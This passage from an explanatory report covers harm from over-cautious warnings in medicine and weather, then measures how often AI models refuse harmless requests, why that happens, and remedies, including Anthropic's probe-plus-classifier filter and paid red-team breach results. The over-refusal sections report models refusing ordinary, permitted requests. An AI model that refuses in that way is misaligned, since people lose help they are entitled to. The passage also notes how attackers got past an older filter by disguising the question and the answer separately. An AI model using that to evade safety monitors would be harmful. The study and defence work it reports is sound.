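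Lu and colleagues used the poisonings as a substitute for suicide attempts because hospitals often failed to record whether an injury was deliberate. Catherine Barber, Matthew Miller and Deborah Azrael objected that this was a poor substitute, since some poisonings are accidents and most people who attempt suicide use other methods. An earlier check of the measure had found that about four in five such poisonings were deliberate, but that they made up fewer than two in five suicide attempts. Barber and colleagues also pointed to national surveys and hospital data that showed no similar rise in attempts by young people.

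That criticism does little to weaken the finding that treatment fell, which comes directly from prescription records. But it makes the harm from less treatment uncertain. For example, a change in which drugs people had at home could alter the number of poisonings without altering the number of attempts.

Counting suicides avoids the problem of substitutes. In 2020, Lu, Stephen Soumerai and others reported that youth suicide had been declining before the antidepressant warnings and rose afterwards, and estimated nearly 6,000 extra deaths by the end of 2010. That estimate assumes the earlier decline would have continued for years. Youth suicide also kept rising in the following decade, even though antidepressant use had recovered, so something else was probably pushing it up.

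A 2024 review in *Health Affairs* by Soumerai and colleagues found 34 studies, 11 of which had designs the reviewers considered strong enough. These generally pointed towards less diagnosis and treatment of depression, more poisonings and more suicides, with no sign that doctors were monitoring patients more closely. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the studies came from the reviewers' own group and all 11 examined the same series of warnings, which reached the whole country at about the same time. Any other national change that made young people more suicidal in those years could have skewed the results of all 11.

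The warnings therefore probably reduced treatment well beyond what the FDA intended, and it is plausible that people died as a result. The number of deaths is much less certain, and none of these estimates subtracts the young people whom the warnings may have protected.

### Warnings on hormone therapy

The FDA has also partly reversed its warnings about hormone products for menopause. In July 2002, researchers stopped part of the Women's Health Initiative, a large American trial, because women taking oestrogen with a progestin had more breast cancer, heart disease, strokes and blood clots than women taking a placebo. Treating 10,000 women for a year led to about eight more breast cancers and eight more strokes. The FDA added boxed warnings to the products in 2003, and millions of women stopped taking them.

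The women in the trial were 63 on average, but most women who want hormones for hot flushes are around 50 and have a lower risk of heart disease and stroke. The warnings also covered low-dose vaginal oestrogen, very little of which reaches the bloodstream. Like a detector with poor discrimination, the regulator treated quite different risks as the same.

Philip Sarrel and colleagues estimated in 2013 that between 18,601 and 91,610 American women had died early over ten years because they avoided oestrogen. The estimate covered women in their fifties who had had a hysterectomy and could therefore take oestrogen without a progestin. The researchers multiplied the difference in death rates between the two groups of women of that age in the oestrogen-only part of the trial by the number of women they assumed had gone without treatment. The highest figure is about five times the lowest because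 the estimate rests on assumptions rather than a count of deaths.

Later evidence gives less support for such a toll. After 18 years, 27.1% of all the women assigned to hormones in the trial had died, compared with 27.6% of those assigned to a placebo. Sarrel's calculation also leaves out a benefit of avoiding hormones. American breast cancer rates fell by about 7% in 2003, and many researchers attribute at least part of the drop to women stopping the combined treatment.

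In November 2025, the FDA announced it would have manufacturers remove the boxed warnings about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia, and it approved the first revised labels in early 2026. It kept a boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining on oestrogen-only products that act on the whole body. Critics complained that the agency had relied on a panel of experts it chose itself instead of a formal advisory committee. Few specialists objected to the change for vaginal oestrogen. The combined pills carry a real risk of breast cancer, and the dispute is mainly about how prominently the warning should appear on the label.

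### Do false alarms make people ignore true ones?

In all these cases, caution caused harm directly. False alarms may also cause harm indirectly, by leading people to ignore later alarms. The threshold rule in the first section omits this effect because it treats each case separately. If every false alarm makes people slightly less likely to respond to a true one, false alarms do more harm than the rule accounts for, and the best threshold is higher.

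About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. In a 2009 study of tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared areas with different shares of false alarms. After allowing for tornado strength and other differences, they found 12 to 29% more deaths and 14 to 32% more injuries where the share of false alarms had been one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas.

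Simmons and Sutter also compared this with the benefit of giving people more time to take shelter. The two effects were about the same size, so the National Weather Service could not save more lives just by changing how readily it issued warnings, and would need better forecasts.

Their data cover storms and casualties but not people's reactions, so they can't show that anybody ignored a warning. Surveys that ask about reactions have had conflicting results. In 2015, Joseph Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter after a warning. In 2019, JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found no such link. People there thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their impressions had no connection with their county's actual record. They had no reason to stop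 trusting the warnings if they hadn't noticed that most were false.

In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer that gave some groups more false alarms than others. Both very high and very low false-alarm rates led to worse decisions, and a slight reduction made no significant difference. Telling participants the probability of frost helped more. A weather service worried about losing trust might therefore do better to publish probabilities than to issue slightly fewer warnings, though results from a road-salting game may not apply to tornado warnings.

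Hospital staff get far more false alarms than people in tornado country do. Barbara Drew and colleagues recorded over 2.5 million alarms from 461 intensive-care patients in 31 days at a hospital in San Francisco. Of the more than 12,000 irregular-heartbeat alarms they checked, 89% were false. Staff who hear alarms all day may become slow to respond or turn the sound down, which is known as alarm fatigue. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received 98 reports of alarm-related incidents between January 2009 and June 2012, including 80 deaths. Some of these incidents had causes other than fatigue, such as alarms that staff had set wrongly or couldn't hear.

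Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at a children's hospital in a study published in 2015. On the general ward, 99% of the alarms from patients' monitors needed no action. Nurses took longer to respond when a patient had set off more such alarms in the previous two hours. Alarm fatigue could explain the delay, but the nurse may also have just checked that patient and correctly judged that nothing was wrong, or been busy with someone else.

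In a project that staff described in 2014, one heart unit at Boston Medical Center removed duplicate alarms and silenced those for minor events. Audible alarms fell by 89%, from 87,823 a week to 9,967, and the staff reported no resulting harm to patients. One unit is too small to rule out a rare harm, but most of those alarms can't have helped patients much.

The cry-wolf effect seems to depend on how often people hear an alarm and how quickly they learn whether it was false. Nurses hear hundreds of alarms in a shift and can check each one within seconds, while a household may get a few tornado warnings a year and never find out whether a tornado touched down ten miles away. This may be why the evidence for lost trust is stronger in hospitals, where almost every alarm is false, than among the public.

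### Which of these studies identify a cause?

The studies fill in the missing counterfactual in different ways, and some ways are more reliable than others.

| Case | What the researchers compared | What they had to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Road-salting experiment | People who received more or fewer false alarms | People act in real emergencies as they do in a game |
| Airport baggage screening | Airports that began screening earlier or later | The starting dates were unrelated to trends in passenger numbers |
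| Japanese energy saving | Regions with higher or lower targets | Nothing else made heat deadlier where targets were high |
| Tornado false alarms | Areas with more or fewer false alarms | The areas were otherwise alike, after adjustment |
| Driving after September 11 | The country before and after the attacks | Road deaths would have followed their earlier pattern |
| Antidepressant warnings | The country before and after the warnings | The earlier trends would have continued |
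| German phase-out | The actual power system and a modelled one | The reactors would have kept running, and the damage estimates are right |
| Avoidance of oestrogen | No comparison of actual deaths | Death rates from a trial apply to women outside it |

The experiment gives the strongest evidence of a cause, because the researchers decided who got more false alarms. The studies of airport screening and Japanese energy saving come next, because each compared places that faced a restriction with places that faced less of it at the same time. A recession or a change in national mood would have affected both groups. The tornado study also compares places, but false alarms weren't assigned to them, and a region whose storms are hard to forecast may be dangerous for other reasons.

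Before-and-after comparisons of a whole country are weaker evidence, but some are stronger than others. The change in driving was sudden, strongest on the roads where Gigerenzer expected it, and gone after a year. Few other explanations fit all of that. The estimate of 6,000 suicides depends on a trend holding for six years, which leaves much more room for other causes. The German and oestrogen figures depend most on assumption, because nobody could observe what would have happened if Germany had kept its reactors or the women had kept taking their pills.

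The studies with the best designs also tend to address the narrowest questions. The screening study reliably estimates how many passengers airlines lost, but it doesn't show whether baggage checks were worthwhile. Only the German study weighs a restriction's losses against its benefits, so it comes closest to testing for over-restriction. Its model could be far off without changing the conclusion, provided that the alternative was to keep the reactors running.

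Governments could get better evidence by introducing restrictions at different times in different places, as American airports did for practical reasons. If the antidepressant warnings had reached some states a year before others, researchers could have compared young people in the two groups, and would probably not still be arguing about the warnings 20 years later.

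## How often do AI systems refuse harmless requests?

Researchers can test AI systems directly, without relying on a government to stagger its rules. They can put the same harmless question to twenty models, or to one model under two sets of instructions, and count the refusals. Others can easily repeat the count, but the result depends heavily on which questions the researchers choose and what they call a refusal.

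### Questions that only look dangerous

Most requests are clearly harmless and models rarely refuse them, so a random sample would contain very few refusals to study. Researchers instead write harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. They also include some harmful questions to identify models that answer everything. A person or another AI model then labels each response.

Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest's safe questions by hand, 25 for each of ten ways a harmless question can resemble a harmful one. Some questions use violent words with a harmless meaning. Others ask about violence in a video game or a fictional character's private details, such as James Bond's social security number.

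Two of the researchers labelled each answer as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, which includes refusing at first and then answering. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. For example, it wouldn't explain how to kill someone in the game *Call of Duty*. Much of this refusal came from the standing instructions Meta supplied with the model, since full refusals fell to 14% without them. Meta dropped the instructions after this and other criticism. OpenAI's GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe questions, mostly those about fictional people's private details.

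XSTest soon became too easy for newer models. For *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the writing of questions to get more and harder ones. They had Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, such as violence and privacy. Mixtral then rewrote each one as five harmless prompts that other models might still refuse. Three other models voted on whether each prompt was safe, and about 80,000 passed. *OR-Bench* also includes a "hard" set of about 1,000 safe prompts that at least three leading models had refused.

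On the hard set, refusal rates ranged from 3.0% for Llama 3.1 70B to 99.8% for Claude 2.1. Some models' refusals were used to help choose the questions, so those models were bound to do badly on them. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the full set of 80,000 prompts, which Cui and colleagues recommend as a better guide to normal use.

Some of the refusals in the hard set may also have been correct. In a check against expert labels, the three-model vote labeled 16% of harmful prompts as safe. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that passed the vote are harmful, or about 1,400 of the 80,000, which is more than the total number in the hard set. Models refuse harmful prompts more often than harmless ones, so the hard set probably contains a disproportionate share of these mislabeled prompts.

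Refusal rates on the benchmark also depend on what the voting models consider harmless. Cui and colleagues excluded Claude 3 Opus from the vote because it called too many prompts unsafe, and the Claude 3 models then had some of the highest refusal rates. The benchmark therefore partly measures disagreement about where harm begins. But being a voter didn't guarantee a low refusal rate, since Gemini 1.5 Pro voted and still refused 88% of the hard set.

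Researchers have since extended the method beyond text. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models that take audio and found that Qwen3-Omni refused 48.80% of harmless queries. Average refusal rates fell when the testers also described the background in writing, so missing context may explain some of the refusals.

### What counts as a refusal?

Labelling answers by hand is slow, so most later studies have used shortcuts. The simplest is to search for phrases such as "I'm sorry". Röttger and colleagues found that this method counted a helpful answer from GPT-4 about a dead hamster as a refusal because the answer began with condolences. The search gave GPT-4 a refusal rate of 13.2% on safe questions, compared with 8.4% by hand, including partial refusals. They also tried GPT-4 as a judge, but it missed most of the partial refusals. Both shortcuts still ranked the models in roughly the same order as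 the human labels.

Searching for set phrases worked tolerably for detecting refusals by older models, which tended to refuse in the same words. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no reason, and 72% of them were identical. Newer models give reasons and vary their wording, so a list of phrases detects their refusals much less reliably.

AI judges also misclassify some responses. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a judge labelled answers from Claude models as engaging with harmful requests when the models had pointed the user to support services instead of giving the help requested. The same error could hide over-refusals. If someone asks a factual question about suicide and gets only a helpline number, a judge might record that the model answered.

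A yes-or-no label also treats a polite refusal that offers a useful alternative the same as a lecture. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) instead has its judge use a five-point scale, from 1 for a direct answer to 5 for a response that scolds the user or refuses even safe related requests.

### An audit of 21 models

Alif Al Hasan and Sumon Biswas carried out the largest of these studies, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*. They gave four sets of prompts to 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and collected about 7.1 million answers. Two AI judges labelled each answer as a refusal, a safe answer or a harmful answer.

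Al Hasan and Biswas report that over-refusal on OR-Bench ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, though their full table includes a few lower figures, down to 0.04% for Mistral-7B. The table below shows results for five of the models. ToxiGen contains hateful and harmless statements about minority groups, and BOLD contains harmless prompts about people and groups, taken from Wikipedia.

| Model | Harmless OR-Bench prompts refused | Harmless ToxiGen prompts refused | BOLD prompts refused | Harmful OR-Bench prompts given a harmful answer |
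|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 50.04% | 0.62% | 11.70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 17.08% | 2.80% | 0.30% |
| Teuken-7B | 4.62% | 32.28% | 1.91% | 8.95% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 3.32% | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 0.93% | 0.00% | 29.71% |

A model's over-refusal rate varies with the benchmark. Airavata refused half of the harmless ToxiGen prompts but fewer than one in a hundred from BOLD. Teuken refused less often than Llama-3-8B on OR-Bench but nearly twice as often on ToxiGen.

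Some models were also more likely to refuse harmless prompts that mentioned certain groups. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of those mentioning Jewish people and 11.52% of those mentioning Latinos, compared with 8.61% on ToxiGen as a whole. Llama-3-8B responded to a prompt expressing pride in being Jewish by saying it couldn't give a response that people might see as discriminatory. That prompt was a statement rather than a request, so it isn't clear how often the model would refuse a Jewish user's question.

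This extra caution did not protect every group. Airavata gave harmful answers to 8.99% of the prompts attacking people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any combination of group and model. A model can refuse too many harmless prompts about one group and give too many harmful answers about another, and an average over all groups would hide both problems.

### Why the refusal rate misranks models

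OR-Bench's harmless and harmful prompts differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference triggers a refusal. *RefusalBench*, which Weidener and colleagues ran in May 2026, addresses this by sorting its 141 questions into 47 matched groups of three. The questions in each group ask for nearly the same protein-design task, but one has a target labelled benign, one borderline and one dual-use. In one group, these targets are a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium and a bacterial toxin that the US government controls.

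Nineteen models answered each question five times, and AI judges labeled the answers. Strict refusals, meaning outright refusals and deflections, ranged from 0.1% of answers for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. Kimi refused the benign questions almost as often as the dual-use ones, so its refusals are very weak evidence that a question is dangerous. For a buyer comparing models, the refusal rate alone is therefore a poor measure of safety.

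Youden's J, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, shows this. The table gives two versions. One counts refusals of dual-use questions as hits. The other instead counts refusals of 15 separate questions that ask for help with something plainly harmful and mention no legitimate purpose.

| Model | All questions refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J, dual-use questions | J, plainly harmful questions |
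|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 | 0.085 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100.0% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.298 | 0.421 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 | 0.970 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 | 0.922 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.004 | 0.013 |

Grok ranks seventh of the 19 models by refusal rate but has the highest J in both versions. Gemini will look like a poor detector to someone who wants models to refuse dual-use questions, but like the second-best model in the test to someone who thinks most people asking them are legitimate scientists. The 15 plainly harmful questions are too few to settle small differences between models, but some differences are large, with Gemini refusing 96% of them and Llama about 1%.

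Counting only strict refusals also misses much of the models' caution. Gemini gave partial help, leaving things out or adding warnings, on 64.3% of the dual-use questions. If Weidener and colleagues had counted partial answers as refusals, the average refusal rate on benign questions would have been 38% instead of 20%.

The 76.6% figure for Claude Opus 4.7 applies to protein design, not to biology in general. Even there, refusal rates varied widely by task. With benign human targets, the four Claude models together refused 10.1% of questions about predicting a protein's structure and 83.6% of those about designing an enzyme. The test also couldn't distinguish a model's refusals from those of any filter its maker had placed around it. All of the Claude refusals on the plainly harmful questions were marked as filtered content, so the figures describe Anthropic's whole service and not just the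 model.

### Do safer models refuse more harmless requests?

Cui and colleagues found that, across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings). They concluded that most models simply accept more over-refusal in exchange for safety. Al Hasan and Biswas compared over-refusal with harmful compliance on OR-Bench. A trade-off should produce a strongly negative correlation between the two, but they found almost none (r = −0.032) and concluded that the two kinds of error are independent.

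Part of the disagreement comes from how each study measured safety. Cui and colleagues counted refusals of harmful prompts, so a model that refuses often for any reason will score high on both safety and over-refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas counted an answer as safe if it did no harm, such as one that corrected a hateful assumption. They also used all 80,000 harmless prompts, while Cui and colleagues based their correlation on the hard set.

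The near-zero correlation also depends on a single model, Airavata, which refused more than three times as many harmless OR-Bench prompts as any other model and still gave many harmful answers. Without it, the correlation in the published figures is about −0.40. This suggests that models that refuse more harmless prompts tend to give fewer harmful answers, although with 20 models the correlation could still be due to chance.

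Neither correlation tells a developer what will happen if they make their own model stricter. Imagine four models:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests helped |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% |
| B | 40% | 10% |
| C | 10% | 10% |
| D | 40% | 40% |

The correlation across these four models is exactly zero, yet any of them would refuse more harmless requests if its developer lowered its threshold for refusing. A and B are equally good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and differ only in their thresholds, which produces the trade-off. C is much better than D at telling the two kinds of request apart, and that difference cancels out the trade-off in the correlation. A strong correlation would be no more informative, because the models in the sample might just happen to be similarly good at telling them apart.

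Researchers have to keep the model the same to see what a stricter threshold does. When Röttger and colleagues gave a small Mistral model instructions to be safe, its full refusals rose from 23.5% to 87.5% for harmful questions and from 0.8% to 9.6% for harmless ones. Cui and colleagues told four models to be safe as well as helpful, and all four refused more prompts, both harmful and harmless.

The models differed widely in how many more harmful prompts they refused for each additional harmless one. The small Mistral model's refusals rose by about seven percentage points on harmful questions for each one-point rise on harmless ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals rose by about 35 percentage points on harmful prompts and 55 on harmless ones. Its d′, the measure of discrimination from the first section, stayed at about 1.4, so only its threshold for refusing had moved. The small Mistral model's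 d′ rose from about 1.7 to 2.5, although the lower figure is imprecise because the model had fully refused only two harmless questions.

Developers who make a model more cautious by instructing it to be therefore face a trade-off between refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones, unless they can switch to a model that better distinguishes the two. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.16% of its harmful prompts. Both rates were lower than Llama-3-8B's, though the difference in harmful answers is less certain because AI judges often disagree about which answers are harmful.

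### Refusals in everyday use

All these rates come from questions that researchers chose because models might refuse them, so nobody can convert them into everyday refusal rates without knowing what people actually ask. Suppose one everyday request in 200 looks as suspicious as an OR-Bench prompt, and a model refuses 40% of those and none of the rest. Its everyday refusal rate would be 0.2%. The one in 200 is invented, and doubling it would double the refusal rate.

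Companies do know what people ask. Anthropic has released three figures based on real use of its Claude models:

| Published figure | When | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 2025 | Extra refusals after adding a filter for weapons-related requests |
| 0.05% | December 2025 | Queries flagged by a newer filter of the same kind |
| Under 5% | 2026 | Sessions in which a filter passed a request to a less capable model |

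The filters behind the first two figures are safety classifiers, separate systems that detect help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version did not raise refusals of ordinary users' requests by a statistically significant amount. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.38% as an increase in refusals of harmless queries, so it excludes harmless queries the model would have refused without the filter.

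The 0.05% figure comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran the newer filter in the background on a month of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 500 per million. Some of the flagged requests may have been dangerous, so the filter's false alarm rate could be even lower. But the figure excludes refusals by the model itself and refusals on other subjects.

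The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% also overstates the new design's benefit. When Cunningham and colleagues compared the designs side by side, the older one flagged 0.073% of queries, so most of the fall must have come from something other than the design, such as different traffic or a different threshold. The newer filter's main advantages were that it resisted attacks better and needed much less computation.

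The third figure is for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026 with filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports Anthropic's statement that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback, in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. A fallback is milder than a refusal because the user still gets an answer. Counting by session also gives a higher rate than counting by request. If each request in a 20-request session had a 0.25% chance of a fallback, about 5% of sessions would have at least one.

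A model's refusal rate can also change while its name stays the same. Anthropic later gave Fable 5 a new classifier and acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

Independent testers got very different results from the same model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a testing company, found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the long tasks in Agents' Last Exam. These results are compatible with Anthropic's figure if few sessions involve biology or cybersecurity. A biologist may see a fallback nearly every time, even though someone who uses the model to plan meals may never see one. Anthropic advises against using its Fable models for professional biology research.

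## Why do AI systems refuse harmless requests, and can this be reduced safely?

A language model first learns to write by predicting text, and at that stage it will answer almost anything. Developers then teach it to refuse harmful requests, often by training it on examples paired with refusals. The model unintentionally learns to refuse some harmless requests too. Researchers have tried to explain how this happens and have developed remedies based on their explanations.

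A remedy that only raises the threshold for refusal will make the model answer more requests overall, both harmless and harmful. Researchers have to measure both false refusals and harmful compliance to see whether a remedy instead helps the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Refusal triggers

Suppose a training example pairs a refusal with a request for help making a fake testimonial video, in which actors pose as real customers. The reason to refuse is that the testimonials are fake, but the request also contains the words "Can you help me" and a plan to make a video, and the example doesn't show the model which part mattered. Xue, Qi and colleagues call this harmless wording a refusal trigger in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026).

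To collect triggers, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to remove only the harm. A request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents legally. They then took a version of Llama 3 with few safety restrictions, trained it to refuse the original requests, and tested it on the harmless rewrites.

The training minimised a weighted sum of two errors:

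total error = α × (error on harmful examples) + (1 − α) × (error on harmless examples)

Before this training, the model refused 3.6% of the rewrites. After training with α at 1, so that only the harmful examples counted, it refused all of them. With α at 0.2, it still refused 71%, but only 45% of looser rewrites such as "Discuss how to safely obtain documents from an office environment". As the explanation predicts, refusals became less common as the wording moved away from the harmful original.

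The remedy is to train on the rewrites too, paired with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues compared 248 of these examples with about 22,000 ordinary harmless ones from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions.

| | Before safety training | Trained with ordinary harmless examples | Trained with rewritten triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused (JailbreakBench) | 10% | 96% | 56% |
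| School maths problems refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Harmful requests not refused (JailbreakBench) | 80% | 0% | 3% |

The rewritten triggers made the model better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, raising Youden's J from 0.04 to 0.41 on the JailbreakBench requests. The refusal threshold also moved, since the model answered slightly more harmful requests. When Xue and colleagues replaced the triggers with looser rewrites, the model again refused more harmless requests and answered fewer harmful ones. A developer could therefore trade one error against the other by adjusting the similarity of the examples.

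The comparison makes the remedy look better than it probably is, because no company would release a model that refuses 96% of school maths problems. With the remedy, refusals in this experiment stayed above their level before safety training on all five sets of harmless requests, although Xue and colleagues write that the remedy brings them below that level. They counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry", which is imprecise.

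### Requests that look alike inside the model

Training a model on one request can change its answer to another if the model's layers turn the two into similar lists of numbers, called representations. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimated how strongly a training step on one request would affect the response to another. The estimated effect was especially strong between harmful requests and harmless ones that sound alarming, and ordinary safety training did not weaken it.

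The two kinds of refusal therefore rose together during training. The probability of refusing even ordinary requests, such as describing how a hurricane forms, reached about 10%, though the finished model could still answer them.

Lu and colleagues' remedy adds a stage of contrastive learning before safety training. Contrastive learning pulls the representations of similar examples together and pushes those of different examples apart. They used 500 harmful requests and 250 alarming but harmless ones from XSTest, applying the method at a middle layer and leaving the later layers unchanged. They then trained the model in the usual way to refuse harmful requests.

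With Llama-3-8B, refusals of harmless OR-Bench prompts fell from 41% to 15%, while unsafe answers to harmful prompts rose from 7% to 9%. With Qwen2.5-7B, false refusals fell from 66% to 29%, and unsafe answers rose from 5% to 6%. By these figures, d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, rose from about 1.7 to 2.4 for Llama and from about 1.2 to 2.1 for Qwen. Most of the improvement therefore came from better discrimination.

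Lu and colleagues also added the same 250 harmless requests to ordinary safety training, without the contrastive stage. Llama 3's false refusals stayed at 41%, so the examples alone didn't explain its improvement. But the contrastive stage also lowered Llama 3's score on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 45% to 39%.

### The pull of harmful examples

Models can refuse harmless requests even after training on similar requests paired with correct, helpful answers. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, investigated why by examining gradients, the directions in which training examples push a model's adjustable numbers.

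Researchers found that harmful examples all change the model in similar ways during training, probably because refusals are so repetitive. Helpful answers vary more, so their effects on the model do too. The combined effect of the harmful examples was also closer to the change that would teach the model to refuse a harmless request resembling a harmful one than to the change that would teach it to answer. Training on harmful examples can therefore make the model more likely to refuse such harmless requests, even when every label in the training data is correct.

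Chen and colleagues also plotted Llama-2-7B's representations of harmful requests and of harmless requests that resemble them. The two groups were distinguishable at layer 13 of 32 but overlapped more in later layers. The model may therefore detect the difference and then partly lose it. The plots can't prove this, because they reduce thousands of dimensions to two.

Their method, GOAL, works as follows:

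1. Compute the gradients of the harmful examples and find the ten main directions they share.
2. Train the model on 200 harmful requests with refusals, and on 200 ordinary requests and 100 harmless lookalikes with helpful answers.
3. Remove from each lookalike's gradient the part that lies along the ten shared directions, and leave the other gradients as they are.
4. Use contrastive learning to push the representations of harmful requests and lookalikes apart.
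5. Change only a block of middle layers, which keeps the computing cost down.

Step 3 subtracts Pg, the part of a lookalike's gradient g that lies along the shared directions, leaving g − Pg. If the shared direction were east and a lookalike pushed the model three steps north and one step east, GOAL would keep only the three steps north.

The table compares GOAL with ordinary training on the same kinds of examples. The harmless prompts come from OR-Bench's hard set, and the harmful ones come from four safety tests.

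| Model | Training | Harmless prompts refused | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | None added | 38% | 2.5% |
| | Ordinary | 42% | 2.3% |
| | GOAL | 30% | 1.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | None added | 74% | 0.2% |
| | Ordinary | 34% | 2.1% |
| | GOAL | 23% | 1.4% |
| Llama-2-13B | None added | 80% | 0.2% |
| | Ordinary | 41% | 0.2% |
| | GOAL | 27% | 0.2% |

On every model, GOAL led to fewer false refusals than ordinary training and no more unsafe answers, so the models got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Their general ability hardly changed. But for the two Llama models, most of the drop in false refusals came from ordinary training that included harmless requests resembling harmful ones. A developer who had never trained on such examples could get much of the benefit just by adding them.

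The lookalikes in the training data came from three of the test sets, including OR-Bench, although Chen and colleagues tested on different prompts. GOAL's advantage was smaller on two sets not used in training. Llama-2-13B refused 3% of the harmless prompts in one set with GOAL, compared with 6% with ordinary training. In the other set, it refused 11% with GOAL and 15% with ordinary training.

These results don't fully confirm the explanation behind GOAL. The method stops the lookalikes from adding to the push towards refusal, but it doesn't weaken the push from the harmful examples, because doing so could make the model less safe. It could therefore work for a somewhat different reason.

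Chen and colleagues also trained three models with Lu and colleagues' contrastive method, which did less well than in the original study. Compared with ordinary training, all three models refused fewer of the hard OR-Bench prompts but gave more unsafe answers, and two refused more of the harmless XSTest questions. Researchers may tune a rival's method less carefully than their own, so this result isn't decisive, but it is a reason to wait for independent tests of GOAL too.

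Another experiment tested whether proper and false refusals depend on the same parts of a model. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights, the adjustable numbers in a model, from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. In one pair, copying all the feed-forward layers' weights made the second model refuse 19 of 30 harmful prompts and 11 of 30 harmless ones. In the other pair, the second model refused 21 of 30 harmful prompts and no harmless ones, though the test included only five harmless prompts. Proper and false refusals can therefore depend on the same parts of a model, but perhaps they don't have to.

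The largest model in these experiments has 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models are thought to have. The methods also require access to a model's internal workings or its training, so only the developer of a closed model such as Claude or GPT-6 can test them on it.

### A cheap check followed by a stronger one

Companies can also reduce false refusals by changing the system around the model. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, the filter that flagged 0.05% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, does this by checking suspicious exchanges twice.

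The first check is a probe, a simple formula that turns the numbers Claude already computes while answering into a danger score. It needs almost no extra computation, so it can monitor every exchange. When the score is high enough, a second classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, also scores the exchange. The system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores.

The probe can have a low threshold because its alarms send a request to a second classifier rather than causing a refusal. In Anthropic's month-long trial, the probe escalated about 55,000 of every million requests, and the full system flagged about 500. The second classifier evaluates the question and answer together. The older design checked them separately, so attackers could get past it by disguising each one.

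Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack four versions of the system. They counted a serious breach when one method of attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons.

| System | Ordinary requests flagged | Serious breaches per million attempts | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 0.073% | 19 | 100 |
| One classifier reading question and answer together | 0.038% | 9 | 150 |
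| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.036% | 9 | 28 |
| Probe followed by a classifier | 0.050% | 5 | 3.5 |

The final system has lower rates of both errors than the older design and uses about a thirtieth of the computation. It flags more ordinary requests than two classifiers run in sequence, so its main advantage over them is that it needs less computation.

The breach figures are less certain than they look. The final system's rate of 5 per million comes from one serious breach in about 198,000 attempts. Even if the final system were no stronger than the older design, it would have about a 12% chance of one breach or none, assuming the attempts were independent. No attacker got answers to all eight questions that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. However, experts outside the paid programme found general methods for getting past the version with two classifiers in sequence.

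An experiment with about 7,000 saved attack exchanges provides better evidence that detectors can get better at telling attacks from harmless conversations. Cunningham and colleagues set each detector to flag 0.1% of the conversations in a public collection, then compared how many attacks got through. Combining the probe with the small classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. The false-alarm rate was the same for every detector, so a change of threshold can't explain the gain.

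Some users may still have gained less than others. At the same overall setting, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

### Safe completions

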